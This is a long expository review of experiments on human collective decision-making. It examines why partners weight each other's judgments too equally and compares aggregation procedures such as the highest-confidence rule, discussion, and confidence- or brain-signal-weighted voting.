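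In the first experiment, one partner moved 55% of the way towards the participant's mark on average, and the other moved 30%. The program generated both partners' initial marks in the same way, so those marks were equally accurate. Participants moved further towards the partner who had moved further towards them (p = 0.002). They liked that partner more, but didn't rate either one as more accurate.

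In a second experiment, with 30 participants, a single partner switched between moving about 50% and about 7% of the way. Participants reciprocated, changing their own movement by about 6 percentage points. Another 30 participants, who did the same task but believed their partner was a computer, didn't reciprocate. They did follow its marks more overall, moving 42% of the way, compared with 34% for participants with a partner they believed was human.

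Participants also rated their own performance lower when their partner ignored them. Someone who believed that rating and cared only about accuracy would have followed the stubborn partner more, but when participants thought the partner was human, they followed that partner less. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring suggest several motives, including a norm of returning favours, a wish to keep one's influence and a wish to punish a partner who gives nothing back. The comparison with a computer supports a social motive but doesn't show which one.

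Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022) repeated the result in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, with 60 people who met before the task and saw photographs of their supposed partners. Participants treated stubborn and open partners alike at first. Over the session, they moved further towards the open partner and less far towards the stubborn one. They responded mainly to what the partner had done on the previous trial, and reciprocated less when they were confident in their own answer.

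The evidence about why people reciprocate is mixed. If they do it to keep their influence, they should stop once they no longer expect the partner to take advice from them. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, when participants expected no future interaction, they followed their partner significantly less in one experiment but not in another. People also reciprocated with a robot in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*. In *I'm not a little kid anymore!*, reciprocity increased with age among children working with an adult, and was clear in ten-year-olds.

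Reciprocity can explain why both members of an unequal pair lean towards equal weights, but the effect may be too small to explain weights that are nearly equal. In the second Freiburg experiment, the partner's openness changed by 43 points and participants' openness changed by about 6, roughly a seventh as much. Suppose Emil should move 30% of the way towards Jonas's estimates and Jonas should move 70% of the way towards Emil's. If each percentage shifted towards the other by a seventh of the 40-point gap, Emil would move about 36% of the way and Jonas about 64%. That is more equal than it should be, but still far from 50% each.

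The effect could build up over a long session as each partner responds to the other, or be stronger between people who know each other. However, these participants were revising their own estimates, not making a joint decision. To test whether reciprocity causes equality bias, a researcher could give people a less accurate simulated partner in the contrast task and vary how often it adopts their answers. If it does, people should overweight the partner mainly when it adopts their answers often.

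### Misjudging who is better

Perhaps partners would share influence less equally if they knew how good each of them was. Yonah and Kessler's participants, who were never told the correct answers, show how badly people can judge themselves. During practice, those who later chose to rely on their own eyes averaged 71% confidence, and those who later chose to rely on the crowd averaged 57%. But the more confident group was no more accurate (67%, compared with 70%).

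If misjudgement caused equality bias, showing people their scores should reduce it. This is one of the few explanations that researchers have tested directly. When Mahmoodi and colleagues showed both partners a running tally of their scores, the bias persisted. The men may not have studied the tally closely, but someone who was well ahead could have seen that at a glance.

The Zurich results show that people can learn from feedback without applying it to social decisions. Feedback corrected participants' underconfidence when they decided for themselves, but it did not change the effect of responsibility. Partners in a pair may similarly know which of them is performing better but continue to settle disagreements as they did before.

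Results from the pairs who negotiated from the start also suggest that ignorance of who is more reliable isn't the main problem. The more reliable partner came to dominate even though the noise in the other's display was kept secret. Partners could therefore find out who had the better evidence, at least when neither had answered in private.

Even with feedback, members can't tell from a score how far to trust each of a partner's confidence ratings. Some of the bias may therefore come from failing to correct misleading ratings, including any that confidence matching has produced, rather than from a mistaken belief about who is better.

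### Sensible caution

Treating a partner as an equal can also be the right decision when a member doesn't yet know which of the two is better. Suppose Emil and Jonas again each report how far his impression stood out from his own noise, and one of them is 70% as sensitive as the other. Emil's best weight for Jonas's report, relative to his own, is then 0.7 if Emil is the better observer and about 1.4 if Jonas is.

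With equal weights, the pair loses only 1.5% of its best possible sensitivity, whichever man is better. If Emil gives his own judgment a weight of 0.7 and turns out to be the weaker observer, the pair loses 6%. He would have to be about 75% sure that he was the better observer for 0.7 to be a better choice than equal weights.

He can do slightly better than either by adjusting the weight gradually. The weight that gives the pair the highest expected sensitivity is

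best partner weight = expected sensitivity of partner / own expected sensitivity

The table shows how this weight should change as Emil wins more disagreements than Jonas, if he knows the size of the gap but starts with no idea who is better. In this example, the better man is right on 80% of trials and the weaker one on 72%.

| Emil's lead in correct answers | Chance that he is the better observer | Best weight for Jonas's report |
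|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.71 |

The better man would gain a lead of about one correct answer every 12 or 13 trials, so he would typically be ten ahead after 125. Caution would therefore justify nearly equal weights at the start, but not by that point. In the 2015 experiments, which had 256 trials, the better men were right in about 70% of disagreements, compared with 61% in this example, so they should have learned even faster.

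Researchers can distinguish caution from bias by checking whether partners move away from equal weights as they learn more, which only cautious partners should do. The experiment with the running tally is the best existing test, and its result is evidence against the explanation that partners were cautious because they were unsure who was better. It doesn't show how cautious the men should have been about each other's confidence ratings.

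Experiments without feedback can't separate egocentrism from sensible doubt in this way. Yonah and Kessler's participants had good reason to trust the crowd, but never saw proof that it was usually right. The same problem affects most comparisons in the advice literature. Someone who gives an unfamiliar adviser's estimate 37% of the weight may be egocentric, or may sensibly doubt a stranger's accuracy. *Context of advice* gives a clearer standard for egocentric discounting: people should give advice at least as much weight as their own estimate when the adviser is at least as accurate as they are. Applying this standard requires knowing how accurate both people are.

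In the Zurich delegation task, participants knew exactly how accurate the experts were, so doubt about the experts can't explain why participants kept too many decisions for themselves. But they got no feedback, so they may have misjudged their own accuracy.

Members' doubts about how well calibrated each other's confidence was could also explain some of the apparent equality bias in Meyen and colleagues' coin-task groups. The reported correlation between the students' stated confidence and the confidence their evidence justified suggests that each extra point of stated confidence reflected only about 0.7 points of justified confidence. Someone who heard one member say 90% and another say 60% should therefore have treated the gap as about 20 points, not 30. A group that did this would appear to give confident members too little weight, even though it was correcting for unreliable ratings.

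In a stricter test, researchers would show members how often each person had been right at each level of confidence before asking them for a joint decision. Members would then know who was better and how far to trust each confidence rating. If they still gave one another's opinions nearly equal weight, caution could no longer explain it, and researchers could vary the social motives one at a time.

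## Which procedures make better use of confidence

A group whose members share influence too evenly can use a rule to decide how much weight each member gets. The simplest is the highest-confidence rule, which adopts the answer of the most confident member. It needs no discussion, so politeness and stubbornness can't affect the decision. For two people with accurate confidence, it is the best rule.

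Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested the rule on people who never worked together. Students at the University of Haifa each did the same 256 trials of the contrast task alone and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat combined 38 of them into 19 virtual pairs of similar accuracy, rescaled everyone's ratings to the same average and spread, and took the more confident answer on each trial. These answers were right more often than the better member's in 18 of 19 pairs.

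In a second study, 60 students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. The table gives the results of both studies, along with those of two experiments in which people compared the lengths of lines or the areas of shapes.

| Task | Better member alone | More confident answer | Less confident answer | Disagreements in which the more confident partner was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
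| Contrast | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% | about 56% |
| Areas of countries | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% | about 63% |
| Populations of countries | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% | about 60% |
| Lines and shapes that most people judge correctly | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% | about 64% |
| Lines and shapes that most people misjudge | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% | about 36% |

The last column can be calculated from the accuracy of the two sets of answers and the number of disagreements. When partners disagreed in the contrast task, the more confident one was right only slightly more often than a coin toss. Settling disagreements by coin toss would have made the pairs right on 67.4% of trials, so following confidence improved their accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

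Choosing the more confident answer helps more when people make different mistakes. Koriat also applied this rule to individuals who judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart. On items that most people judged correctly, the more confident of a person's two answers was right 82.5% of the time, compared with an average of 81.2% for the two sessions. Pairing different people produced a larger gain. A person's two answers were strongly correlated (0.63), while those of two different people were almost unrelated (0.02).

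Adding a third person raised accuracy in the contrast task from 69.9% to 71.9%. However, Koriat didn't compare these trios with a majority vote, which needs no confidence ratings and might have done as well.

These tests provide little evidence about equality bias between people of unequal competence, because Koriat matched the partners on accuracy. Rescaling the ratings also removed differences in how confident the partners generally were. The rule still worked with the original ratings in the first two studies, but only for these well-matched pairs.

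### Questions that mislead most people

The rule did harm on lines and shapes that most people misjudged (last row of the table). The more confident answer was right less often than even the weaker member's (25.2%), so a pair would have done better to follow its less confident member.

In Koriat's examples, the more confident person is more likely to be right when people choose between Oslo and Copenhagen as the capital of Norway, but more likely to be wrong when they choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia.

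Koriat explains this with a model in which people answer by recalling a few clues, and feel confident if the clues agree. People with similar experience recall much the same clues. If most of those clues point to Sydney, most people will say Sydney, and they will feel surer than the few who say Canberra. Confidence therefore follows how popular an answer is, and popular answers are usually but not always right. The log-odds rule would fail in the same way, because it also follows the more confident member of a pair.

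Whether a pair should use the rule depends on how many of the items are misleading. With the lines and shapes, the rule scored 3.4 points higher than the better member on ordinary items and 6.7 points lower on misleading ones. At those rates, it beats the better member as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. Overall, the rule scored about a point higher than the better member on the line items, a fifth of which were misleading, and about the same on the shape items, two fifths of which were misleading.

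Misleading questions seem to be much rarer when nobody selects them. Koriat paired European countries at random, and on 150 of the 167 questions that allowed a comparison, people who answered correctly were more confident on average than people who answered wrongly. But the questions groups discuss usually aren't chosen at random. A committee that discusses only difficult or surprising cases may face many more misleading ones.

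Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the University of Basel, asked in The Psychologist whether any cues could show in advance that a question will mislead the crowd, so that a team could follow its least confident member instead. But the less confident partner was still wrong about two thirds of the time on misleading items, because both partners often chose the same wrong answer. On questions with only two options, a team that had such a cue and also knew which answer was more popular could get every misleading question right by choosing the other answer.

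### Talking about misleading questions

Discussion might solve this problem, since someone who knows that the capital is Canberra can explain how they know. Koriat tested this in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015) with 80 real pairs. Half compared lines, and the other half judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which many people wrongly believe. Partners answered alone and then agreed on a joint answer.

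Talking helped with ordinary questions and did harm with misleading ones. Here are the results for geography.

| | Alone, before talking | Joint answer | Alone, after talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 79.5% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| Misleading questions | 34.1% | 21.1% | 25.7% |

The pairs who compared lines showed the same pattern. Half of their items and a third of the geography questions were misleading, and the pairs did not do significantly better or worse overall than their average member in either experiment.

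Talking also made people more confident in their mistakes. When partners settled on the wrong answer about a misleading pair of lines, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. That can make a mistake more harmful if people act on it. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which decision errors increased more among overconfident pairs than among underconfident or well-calibrated ones.

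When partners disagreed, they chose the more confident partner's answer only 58% of the time on questions about lines and 65% on those about geography. Koriat found that the highest-confidence rule, which always picks that answer, would have lowered accuracy less than talking did on the misleading questions, so the pairs didn't go wrong by following confidence too strictly. The rule would also have raised accuracy less than talking did on the ordinary questions.

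Koriat suggests that the arguments people exchanged made the difference. If each partner remembers a different reason for believing that Lima is west of Miami, each will find the other's reason persuasive. In the geography experiment, partners who had separately given the same answer abandoned it together about 10% of the time, whereas any rule based only on their original answers and confidence would have kept it.

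Arguments are more useful when members can show that an answer is right than when they can only report an impression, such as which circle looked darker. Koriat describes experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which groups solving reasoning problems tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had found it, even when that member was less confident than those who were wrong. For problems like these, members should explain their reasoning before anyone counts votes or compares confidence.

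### When one partner is much better

*Does interaction matter?* compared the highest-confidence rule with the decisions of real pairs whose members had not been matched on ability. The data came from *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, in which 29 pairs of men used markers to show their confidence. On each of 256 trials, the men saw each other's ratings, and a randomly chosen partner settled any disagreement. In 15 pairs, the men could also talk, but the results were similar with and without talking, so the researchers combined them.

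The rule did better than always following the better member when the weaker one was more than about 60% as sensitive, and worse below that threshold. The weighted confidence sharing model predicts a much lower threshold of 41%. The model and the rule are equivalent if each man's rating rises in step with his ratio of strength to noise, but the actual ratings were cruder. They had only five steps, and each man had to decide for himself what a "3" meant.

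Real pairs did about as well as the rule when the weaker member was more than 80% as sensitive as the better one, and did better than the rule when the gap was wider. When the weaker member was half as sensitive, the rule's sensitivity was about 7% below the better member's, according to the fitted lines, and the real pair's was about 5% above it. Koriat mentions a study of clinical diagnosis by Hautz and colleagues in which real groups also beat the rule.

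This is evidence against strict equal weighting. If each man had given his partner's rating the same weight as his own, the pair would have followed the higher rating every time, as the rule does. Unequal pairs must also have used other information. Their advantage over the rule didn't depend on rescaling the ratings, because it remained when the researchers applied the rule to the original numbers.

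The men may have noticed whose confidence was more reliable. The researchers measured how well each man's confidence ratings separated his right answers from his wrong ones and found that the partner with the better score tended to win more disagreements. Differences in this score accounted for about a third of the variation in who won (R² = 0.32).

That figure alone doesn't show that the men judged each other's reliability. Sensitive observers may score well on this measure and also give higher ratings, because they see some targets very clearly and are both right and confident about them. They would then win more disagreements even if the pair just followed the higher rating. The fact that unequal pairs beat the rule is stronger evidence, because following the higher rating can't explain it.

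These results are compatible with Mahmoodi and colleagues' finding that partners weighted each other's opinions too equally. Someone who should give their partner's opinion a weight of 0.6 but gives it 0.8 will do better than the highest-confidence rule and still show equality bias.

The two findings may come from some of the same people. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions*, which had ethical approval from Aarhus University in Denmark, describes what appear to be the same 29 pairs, split the same way into 14 who only saw each other's ratings and 15 who could also talk. Mahmoodi and colleagues tested pairs in Denmark with a very similar procedure. It is unclear whether their pairs included any of these men, so it would be unwise to count the two studies as independent evidence about how partners share influence.

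People can also make good use of confidence when neither partner is better. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* describes an experiment that adjusted the difficulty of the task so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Partners settled far more of their disagreements correctly than the half they would have got right by tossing a coin (t(31) = 8.32, p < 0.001). They could see how much each of them was willing to bet on an answer, but they couldn't have done this well by learning who was right more often.

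*Does interaction matter?* also tested whether rescaling confidence ratings before comparing them helps. It helped slightly when the weaker member was more than 60% as sensitive as the better one, because it removed meaningless differences in how the men used the scale. It hurt slightly when the gap was wider, because the better man's higher ratings were then partly justified by his greater sensitivity. Before correcting for a member's habit of sounding sure, a chair should therefore check whether that member is right more often.

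### Deciding together from the start

Groups can also change when people talk. In the visual search experiments in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, unequal pairs did better when they negotiated an answer from the start than when they answered privately first.

This procedure needs no confidence ratings or records of past performance, but the researchers acknowledge that, under ideal conditions, groups may do worse when members influence one another early. Partners of similar ability could lose the most. If one speaks first and the other goes along, the pair may end up with one independent judgment instead of two.

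Misleading questions are another risk. If a group is asked for the capital of Australia and most members first think of Sydney, the first person to speak will probably say Sydney, and someone who vaguely remembers Canberra may never mention it. Having members answer privately at least records that minority view. The experiments used visual targets that one partner had often seen better, so they don't show what happens when both partners share a misconception.

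Early influence doesn't always make larger groups less accurate either. In *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, simulated agents chose between distinct options and then voted. Influence improved the outcome because it spread information among them before the vote. Real people may spread bad information just as readily as good, and a simulation can't show which they will spread.

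A useful next experiment would have partners record private answers but keep them hidden during the discussion. If equality bias shrank, the problem would be seeing the two answers side by side rather than committing to them, and groups could record private opinions without adding to the bias.

### Weighting votes by response times and brain signals

Researchers have also tried to infer confidence from speed, since faster answers tend to be more confident. *Does interaction matter?* tested a rule that adopts the faster partner's answer. The rule beat the better member in only five of the 29 pairs and did clearly worse than the highest-confidence rule. Adjusting for men who were habitually fast or slow might have improved the results, but a programming error prevented this.

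In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, Valeriani, Cinel and Poli (2017) combined response times with electrical signals from the scalp. Participants saw a picture of penguins in the Arctic for a quarter of a second and judged, as quickly as possible, whether it also contained a polar bear. A quarter of the pictures did. A program learned which signals and response times went with each person's correct answers, then estimated how likely that person was to be right on new trials.

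Ten people worked alone in each of the first two experiments. The researchers then combined their answers into every possible group and weighted each vote by the program's estimate. In the second experiment, they also tried weighting votes by participants' stated confidence.

The biggest gains over a majority vote came in groups with an even number of members. A majority vote settles ties at random in these groups, while almost any sensible weighting can break them. Valeriani and colleagues found less consistent gains in odd-sized groups. In the first experiment, the program's weights beat a majority vote in groups of three but not in groups of five, seven or nine.

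The choice of weights may be partly responsible. Valeriani and colleagues weighted each answer by its estimated probability of being right instead of by the log odds. This gives the formula an equality bias of its own. An answer with a 90% chance of being right gets only 1.5 times the weight of one with a 60% chance, compared with more than five times under the optimal rule, which uses log odds. If all the weights are between 50% and 100%, even a member who is certain cannot outvote two others.

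Stated confidence did nearly as well as the program. In the second experiment, weighting by stated confidence significantly beat a majority vote in groups of two and in groups of four to eight. The program did better than stated confidence in even-sized groups, worse in groups of five and seven, and about equally well in groups of three and nine. Its 64 electrodes added little, even though the program had learned from trials with known answers and the stated ratings were used uncorrected. The groups also came from the same ten people and overlapped heavily, so the significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are.

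In a third experiment, the members of seven pairs answered privately, saw their partner's answer and confidence, and then answered again. Their first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the isolated participants in the second experiment. Someone who said "no bear" every time would have been wrong only 25% of the time. The second answers were no better, and stated confidence was barely related to whether the answers were right (p = 0.052).

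When the researchers combined the pairs into groups of four to ten people, weighting votes by stated confidence produced worse decisions than a simple majority vote. The program's weights still beat both methods because its estimates continued to separate right answers from wrong ones.

It is less clear that communication made the confidence ratings worse. The experiments used different volunteers, and the 14 people in pairs may have been worse at the task to begin with. Their errors increased over the session, while those of isolated participants decreased, which could mean that seeing a partner's responses gradually changed how people answered. But the sessions with partners were longer, so tiredness could have contributed. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work alone or with a partner, in sessions of the same length.

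### What each procedure needs to know

These procedures differ in how much a group has to know about its members before it can use them safely.

| Procedure | What the group needs to know | When it is likely to do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Only the members' answers | One member has much better evidence than the rest |
| Highest-confidence rule | Who is surest on this question, on a scale that everyone uses alike | Partners differ greatly in ability, or the question misleads most people |
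| Confidence-weighted majority vote | How often each member is right at each level of stated confidence, and how much evidence they share | Some members exaggerate more than others, or all share a misconception |
| Private answers, then discussion | Nothing in advance, but members must notice whose confidence is reliable | Members give one another too much or too little credit |
| Negotiation from the start | Nothing in advance, but members must be able to tell who has the better evidence | Members are about equally good, or the first speaker is wrong |
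| Weights from brain signals and response times | Each member's signals on many earlier trials with known answers | The group has no such trials to learn from |

The hardest requirement to meet is a record of who was right. Suppose a pair wants to check whether following its more confident member beats tossing a coin. If the more confident member is right in 63% of disagreements, as in the questions about areas of countries, the pair needs about 115 disagreements with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figure is 56%, as in the contrast task, it needs about 500. Two radiologists who later learn the correct diagnoses could collect that many, but a committee that meets once a month and seldom learns whether it was right could not.
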